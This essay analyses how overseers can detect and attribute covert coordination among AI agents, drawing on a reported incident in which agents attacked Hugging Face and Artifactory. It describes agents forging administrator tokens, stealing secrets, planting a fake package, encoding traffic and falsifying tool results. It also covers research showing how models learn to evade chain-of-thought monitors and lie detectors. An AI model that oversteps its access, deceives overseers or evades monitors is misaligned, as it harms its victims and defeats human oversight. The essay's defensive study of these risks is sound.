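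Agents can also steal keys. At 08:46 that same morning, agents broke into Artifactory and took the key it used to sign administrator tokens, the digital passes that give control of the server. They used the key to forge a token, and Artifactory accepted it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the stolen key material and the forging code in the cache and made another working token. Anyone who checked only the signatures would have taken these agents for legitimate administrators.

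An agent may not need the signing key if it can trick the system that holds it into signing a token. On 26 June, agents submitted a forged token with an invalid signature to Artifactory. Because of a flaw, Artifactory returned an administrator token with a valid signature.

### Planted evidence and disguised style

Investigators of cyberattacks have long had to allow for planted evidence. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a Rich header, a block of data in which Microsoft's software records the tools used to build a program. This header matched one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

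The security company Kaspersky showed in *The devil's in the Rich header* (2018) that the match was a forgery. The header indicated an old version of Microsoft's compiler, but other parts of the program could only have come from a newer one. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others.

The possibility of planting limits how much any match can prove. Suppose a suspect always leaves a certain trace. Let *c* be the chance that a different culprit would leave it by coincidence, and *f* the chance that a different culprit would plant it. The likelihood ratio for the suspect's guilt is then:

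likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (*c* + *f*)

If *c* is one in a billion and *f* is 2%, the ratio is only about 50. A more distinctive trace would make *c* smaller, but the ratio could not rise above 50 unless *f* also fell. A trace that investigators are known to rely on may have a higher *f*, because there is more reason to plant it.

Copying one trace is much easier than making it agree with the rest of the evidence. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the program's code. An overseer can similarly compare an agent's handle with the actions in its transcript.

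Agents can also leave a false trail without planning to. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with real users' exposed credentials, so an investigator who trusted the account names would have suspected the wrong people. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face named no culprit and said only that the attack appeared to use a framework built for security research.

Writing style is another trace that an author can disguise. For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked people who knew nothing about analyzing writing style to either hide their own style or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. When people hid their style, methods for identifying authors did no better than guessing. Imitation led the methods to misidentify the author up to 67% of the time.

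Disguising a style can leave traces of its own. *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012) describes a classifier that separated disguised writing from ordinary writing with an F1 of 0.966. Such a classifier can show that an author is hiding something, but not who the author is. It also needs training examples of disguised writing, which an overseer of AI agents may not have.

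Software can disguise code automatically. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, built a tool that rewrites a program without changing what it does, choosing the changes that best mislead a classifier. On code from 204 programmers, it reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also imitate a chosen programmer, which could direct suspicion at an innocent person. Ghaleb identified coding agents from ordinary pull requests, so an agent trying to pass for another product could be much harder to identify.

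### What makes a record hard to falsify

A record is hardest to falsify when it is written by a system the agent cannot access, nobody can change old entries unnoticed, and an independent second record covers the same events. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

Engineers can make changes to old entries detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that becomes completely different if the data changes. Each entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

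*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If an agent alters entry 40 in a log of 100, fingerprints 40 to 100 will no longer match. An agent that controls the whole file could recalculate them all, so the overseer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate machine. The agent then can't change any entry covered by the last saved fingerprint without being caught.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that protects every log entry made before an attacker takes over the machine. It can't ensure that later entries are true, because the attacker then controls what goes into the log.

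### Checking transcripts against the board

A separate mechanism wrote OpenAI's transcripts, which partly protected them from tampering. Agents could edit the logs in their own containers, but this did not change the transcripts. Many agents suspected this, and one described the local log as "Not source of truth". But the transcripts relied on tool results that agents had learned to falsify.

To catch a false result, an overseer needs a record from the system that the agent acted on. For example, a transcript might show an agent printing a harmless word, while the package server recorded an upload from that agent at the same moment. The conflict would expose the falsification even if the transcript looked normal.

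METR matched board messages to the actions that wrote them, which provides some of this protection. An agent would have had to make the board and the transcript agree to fake a matched message. The board also filled gaps in the transcripts. Two of the messages that METR could not match to an action came from an agent whose container had reset, erasing both the transcript of that period and the agent's memory of it. The messages survived on the board, and the agent later noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

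But this check can't reveal deleted messages, because METR sampled only messages still on the board. To find deletions, an overseer would have to look for posts that appear in the transcripts but not on the board. METR's database of messages from the transcripts contains about 110,000 that seem distinct, far more than the roughly 70,000 messages and files on the board. METR attributes the excess mainly to duplicates and to posts that failed, for example because they were too long. A few hundred deletions could easily go unnoticed in a difference that large. A separate server log of successful posts would make them much easier to find.

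### Checking cache entries

Cache entries are weaker evidence than transcripts because agents could write to the cache directly. Even an entry with a trusted name may have false contents. Starting on 9 July, agents tried to get Artifactory to store their own software under the name of a trusted package used in cybersecurity tests, and they succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the fake package.

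An overseer can detect this kind of substitution by comparing the stored file's hash with that of the genuine file, as long as the agents can't change the reference copy. noze reports that Hugging Face did a similar check after the attack and found that its published software still matched the expected hashes.

Hashes don't help with the messages on the board, because there is no genuine version to compare them with. OpenAI copied the board only after agents had gained enough access to edit it. Earlier daily copies, kept in storage that the agents could not reach, would have shown whether the agents changed anything.

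### Checking a victim's logs

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from a log that the agents could have altered. The agents had full administrator control of the outside sandbox that held the log, according to the company's explanation, quoted by Schneier. Hugging Face then matched the actions in the log with records from its own platform. This makes large-scale forgery unlikely, because the agents would have had to know what those records contained and make the log agree with them.

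The agents could also reach some of Hugging Face's own records, because they had gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure. Records of network traffic may be safer if separate equipment collects them, because an agent that controls one machine can't necessarily alter them. noze reports that Hugging Face used such records to rule out bulk copying from one of its internal databases.

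Evidence that seems to be missing may be present but unreadable. The agents had compressed and encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agents' encoding key. An overseer should keep even logs that look like noise, because someone may be able to decode them later.

The agents also left files outside both companies' logging systems. HiddenLayer, a security company, examined tools and stolen data that the agents had stored in public Hugging Face repositories. Two of these repositories were still open to anonymous visitors when HiddenLayer's software reached them. Hugging Face had also uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers can still obtain them. Deleting the repositories would not have removed those copies. Outsiders can use the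 files to check some of Hugging Face's account, although this record is not completely independent because Hugging Face hosted the repositories and made the uploads.

The tools that monitor agents need protection too. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring. The tool had raised its alert more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets, so it was too late for them to suppress it.

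## Do traces survive when agents are trained against the detector?

An agent that forges a tool record has to do it during its run, and the attempt may itself leave evidence. But training can change an agent's habits before the run starts. If training rewards agents whose coordination goes undetected, the habits that would reveal it may disappear without any agent deciding to hide them. How likely this is depends on the optimisation pressure the agents have faced.

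### Four kinds of pressure

Some traces have faced no training pressure because nobody has acted on them. OpenAI gives this as a reason to expect a reasoning model's chain of thought to be informative, because the model learns in training that it can think there without being penalized. The same argument applies to file names and download patterns that have never led to an agent being penalized.

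An agent that knows someone is watching can change its behaviour within a single run, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to alter their transcripts for an imaginary grader. How well this works depends on the trace. In a study of how far models can control their own chains of thought, OpenAI found that larger models had more control, but that control weakened with longer reasoning and further training. It concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time. This is only modestly reassuring here, because an agent can choose a new file name much more easily than it can disguise a long train of reasoning. OpenAI also warns that "metagaming", meaning reasoning about tests and oversight that lie outside the task itself, may stop appearing in the chain of thought as training continues, so an overseer may be unable to tell that an agent is doing it.

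Developers create a different pressure when they keep fixing or discarding whatever the detector flags. In early July 2026 OpenAI blocked some of the routes its agents had used, and within days agents were writing messages in directory names instead of files. Willison describes a similar episode on a dormant German developer wiki, where agents apparently run by OpenAI made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Neither fix penalised the agents for being conspicuous, and the new traces were about as easy to notice as the old ones. But if people close only the channels they notice, a growing share of the channels still in use will be ones that nobody has noticed.

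Training that penalises the flag itself puts the most direct pressure on traces. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. If each flag reduces the reward, an agent can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer coordinating or by coordinating without leaving the trace.

Discarding flagged models and penalising them can therefore both result in no flags, but leave the developer with very different agents. Suppose 60% of the models a developer might train never coordinate secretly, 30% do so in a way the detector flags, and 10% do so undetected. The table shows what the developer could end up with.

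| What the developer does | Models that don't coordinate | Models that coordinate unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Discards flagged models and keeps the rest | 86% | 14% |
| Penalises flags, and the flagged models stop coordinating | 90% | 10% |
| Penalises flags, and the flagged models learn to hide | 60% | 40% |

The detector raises no flags in any of these rows. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* applies the logic of the top row to models that conceal their real aims. A penalty that only filters out the models a monitor catches makes both a well-behaved model and a well-hidden schemer more likely. The essay concludes that, in this simple version, developers should almost never train against such a monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable, tentatively arguing that training on imperfect signs of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, but it accepts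 that this also partly rewards concealment. Much of the disagreement is about whether real training is closer to the middle row or the bottom one.

Discarding is safer than penalising only if the developer starts over each time. A developer who keeps every change that made the flags go away is gradually training against the detector by hand.

### When hiding pays

A simple choice model shows how a detector can turn visible coordination into hidden coordination. Suppose coordination is worth 10 points to an agent, getting caught costs 20, and hiding costs 3. The overseer catches visible coordination 80% of the time and hidden coordination 10% of the time. The expected values are:

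visible coordination: 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6

hidden coordination: 10 − 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +5

Not coordinating is worth 0, so the agent hides. Now suppose the overseer adds a second detector that the agent has not adapted to, and the two together catch hidden coordination 40% of the time:

hidden coordination, two detectors: 10 − 3 − 0.4 × 20 = −1

The agent now does best by abstaining. If the second detector's mistakes are independent of the first's, it needs to catch only a third of hidden cases by itself to bring the combined detection rate to 40%, since 1 − 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.4. But the effect lasts only while adapting takes the agent a lot of effort. If another 4 points of effort would bring the rate back down to 10%, hiding would be worth +1 and the agent would coordinate again.

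In the model, the overseer never punishes innocent agents. If the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of them, with the same penalty of 20, abstaining would also be worth −1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer abstaining. More detectors usually mean more false positives, so adding them can weaken the deterrent as well as strengthen it.

The model also assumes that the agent acts alone. Suppose ten agents coordinate, each has an independent 10% chance of giving itself away, and one mistake exposes them all. The overseer would then catch the group about 65% of the time, and hidden coordination would be worth about −6 to each member. Larger groups should therefore find it harder to hide, unless all the members have learned the same effective method.

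Real agents may not know the odds, and may not calculate at all. Training can still lead them to hide, even if none has reasoned about a detector, because it strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward.

Finally, the model keeps the gain from coordination fixed, although an overseer may be able to change it. If the gain fell from 10 to 4, hidden coordination would be worth −1 even with a single detector. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and could do more reasoning, so the gain evidently varies. METR's Ajeya Cotra, in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, calls securing only the test environment a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. Some evidence suggests that developers can change behaviour without penalising a trace. OpenAI found that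 its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the scaffold and system prompt of its public products.

### Models trained against a monitor

Experiments with single models show that penalising a model when a detector flags it can lead it either to behave well or to hide its misbehaviour better. At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. According to the summary in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025), the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer set off the monitor.

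Skaf and colleagues then tested whether a model could keep using reasoning it had learned to disguise. They penalised particular words the model needed for its task, and it replaced them with its own code. The model still relied on the code to reach its answers. When the researchers inserted a fixed code symbol into the reasoning on one task, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance. In another task they penalised certain characters' names, and the model also began to disguise names it had not seen in training.

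This is weaker evidence about realistic monitors because the monitor only searched for forbidden words. A language model reading the same text might have understood the code. In the main version of the task with the fixed symbol, only one of three training runs produced a working code within six hours.

The experiment closest to the choice model comes from Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a probe as a lie detector while preparing training data. A lie that escaped the detector earned 2 points, an honest answer earned 1, and a lie that the detector caught lost 1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth:

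2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This beats the honest answer only when *t* is below one third. Yet models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time once *t* fell below roughly 70% to 75%. The likely reason is that training favoured lies that got past the detector, which then caught a much smaller share of these models' lies than *t* suggests. The 10% in the choice model could mislead in the same way if an overseer measured it on agents that had not yet learned which methods work.

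Models lied much less in other conditions. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a model trained in the same way lied in 8% of its answers. Models that learned from a fixed set of examples, and so had less chance to explore, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also reduced lying.

The trace did not disappear completely, even in a model that had learned to lie. After training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, one model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of these lies scored below the alarm threshold. But many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but produced more false positives. Cundy and Gleave ran this detector on the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. This makes the result more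 relevant to an overseer who judges agents by their outputs.

All these models were small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may give detectors clearer signals, but Cundy and Gleave also expect such models to need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

### From private reasoning to traces between agents

Hidden reasoning only has to make sense to the model that wrote it, whereas coordinating agents have to understand one another. This is easier for copies of one model because they share weights, so a training update that teaches one copy to write a disguised message can also teach the others to read it. *Hidden in Plain Text* showed in 2024 that pressure of this kind can lead to hidden messages between agents.

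Traces that an agent doesn't write itself, such as server logs, should be harder to train away than signs in its written reasoning. To avoid a log entry showing that it opened another agent's file, the agent has to leave the file alone, find another route or tamper with the log. Penalizing that entry therefore has a fair chance of stopping the contact, while an agent penalized for an odd file prefix will probably just change the prefix.

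| Trace | What an agent has to do to avoid leaving it | Likely effect of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Odd name or prefix | Choose another name | The name changes |
| Synchronised activity | Wait, and work more slowly | The timing changes, at some cost in speed |
| Opening another agent's files | Find another route or do without them | The contact moves or stops |
| Acting on another agent's private results | Do without the results | The coordination loses its value |

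Whether traces survive also depends on who holds the evidence. Hugging Face's logs played no part in training OpenAI's agents, so the agents had never been penalized for leaving traces in them. So by default, a developer doesn't train its agents against a victim's detector, at least until the developer uses the incident in training.

### Unauthorised communication during OpenAI's training

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

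OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a side effect of legitimate training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, which teaches them that collaboration is useful. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced the habit, presumably because the shared information helped agents earn reward.

The increase shows that training can encourage coordination without anyone intending it, but not that the agents were learning to hide it. OpenAI counted these cases by searching the agents' reasoning, so the communication it found was still recognisable there. The count would have missed any agents that had learned to communicate without mentioning it in their reasoning.

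The size of the increase is also uncertain. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Such a monitor might detect the forms that coordination took late in training more easily than earlier forms, which would exaggerate the increase. The finding also comes from a single training run.

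OpenAI plans to respond partly through training. It will use more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning, and it is building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also using more graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its security team is adding tripwires (decoys meant to expose any intruder that touches them) and automated probers that check whether its controls work.

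These measures could interfere with one another. Rewarding an agent for stopping when a task is impossible makes coordination less attractive without penalising any particular trace. This looks promising, since nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model had solved. But a reward model that penalises agents for writing in a shared folder might only teach them to write somewhere else. If it also relied on the same evidence as the monitors, the monitors could stop detecting the communication even though it continued.

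### Which traces would disappear first

Agents that coordinate leave many kinds of trace, and ordinary logs already record a lot of them. Suppose an overseer checks for 20 kinds, and agents leave each one only 10% of the time. If the traces are independent, there is still an 88% chance that at least one remains. An agent that has learned to suppress one trace may also produce another. For example, an agent that avoids a shared folder might make unusual network requests instead.

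Checking many traces also raises the false positive rate. If innocent agents leave each of the 20 traces 1% of the time, about 18% of them will leave at least one. To keep false positives down, the overseer has to rely mainly on the few traces that innocent agents seldom leave. Those traces will produce most of the correct flags, so a penalty for flags will fall on them first.

Weak traces are a poor replacement for strong ones. If training removes a trace with a likelihood ratio of 900, the overseer would need about ten independent traces with a ratio of 2 each to make up for it, and copies of one model in the same scaffold are unlikely to leave that many independent traces. The most promising traces are strong ones that agents can't remove without giving up the benefit of coordinating, such as the use of another agent's private results.

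### Keeping a detector out of training

A detector kept out of training can show whether the detector used in training still works. Suppose agents are trained against detector A while the overseer reserves detector B for testing. If A's flags almost disappear but B's hardly change, the agents have probably learned to evade A. If both fall, the agents may be coordinating less. Cundy and Gleave recommend such held-out monitoring for anyone who trains with a lie detector.

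The main objection is that evasion learned against some detectors can carry over to unfamiliar ones, as *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found. Combining detectors in that study reduced the problem but did not remove it. Detector B will therefore be most useful if it relies on quite different evidence from detector A. For example, if A examines the agents' reasoning, B could examine a server's access records.

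Repeated use also weakens a held-out detector. Suppose the detector catches a secretly coordinating model 60% of the time, and the developer trains a new model whenever it raises an alarm. If every new model coordinates secretly, at least one of the first five has a 92% chance of passing. The developer should therefore count the failed attempts rather than treat the eventual pass as the only test.

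Developers can also train against a held-out signal by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had read the chains of thought of several released models during training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no clear damage to its ability to monitor the affected models. Redwood Research mostly agreed but pointed out that the tests could have missed a rare and important loss of that ability.

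Its example shows how few runs might be enough to cause such a loss. The affected grader was involved in 1.5% of training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model had mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time. That would be about 15 runs in every million, yet training on this scale might still have taught the model not to mention such aims, and the general measure of how easy it was to monitor could have stayed the same. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the mistake suppressed this sort of evidence. A trace of coordination would be vulnerable in the same way, because it might also appear in very few runs.

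Training can affect a model's reasoning even without accidental grading. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's final outputs can change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit the older model's habits. An overseer who wants to keep a detector out of training has to check where the training data came from as well as what the graders could read.

### Secrecy and rotation

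Agents that know nothing about a detector can't adapt to it precisely, but they may guess wrong about it in harmful ways that the overseer can't control. OpenAI's agents wasted their effort on a check that its grader didn't include. In many cases, agents that already had the correct flag kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they thought the flag wouldn't be enough.

Keeping a detector secret also gives little protection once it influences training. Each penalty provides some information about what triggered the detector, and over many runs a model can learn to avoid triggering it without knowing that it exists.

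Rotating detectors makes it harder for agents to predict which one they will face. Suppose agents have learned to evade detector A, which now catches them 10% of the time, while detector B would catch them 70% of the time. If the overseer picks one at random for each run, it catches them 40% of the time on average, which is enough to deter the agent in the choice model. Rotation works after training, when penalties no longer change the agents. If the developer also rotated the detectors during training, agents could learn to evade both.

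### Planting cases to measure what the detector misses

Even with these precautions, the overseer doesn't know how much a detector still catches. Suppose it used to flag 80 out of 100 cases of coordination a month and now flags 10. There may be only 12 or 13 cases now, if it still catches 80% of them, or there may still be 100, if it now catches only 10%. To tell which is true, the overseer can plant known cases of coordination and count how many the detector finds.

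An overseer can also use planted cases to estimate how many real cases a detector could have missed. A detector that catches 40% of cases has less than a 5% chance of missing six in a row, so an overseer who finds nothing can be fairly confident that there were no more than five. If the detector catches only 10%, its chance of missing 28 in a row is still slightly above 5%, so the overseer can't rule out 28 cases by the same standard. The overseer needs many planted cases to measure the catch rate well, because a detector that finds 18 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

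The measured rate applies to real coordination only if the planted agents hide as well as real ones do. If staff script the planted agents, the test may show only that the detector can find what the staff thought of. The overseer also needs to keep the results out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the concern that training against honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) could make a model better at recognising tests. The model might then behave well in planted cases and coordinate elsewhere.

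A planted message can also start the behaviour it is meant to measure, just as stray notes led agents to collaborate in OpenAI's training runs. The overseer should therefore plant cases in a sealed copy of the environment, where no working agent can find them. The most informative planted agents would be ones trained against the detector, because they would show which traces remain after agents have learned to avoid leaving the obvious ones. Ghanem designed such an experiment but has not reported running it.
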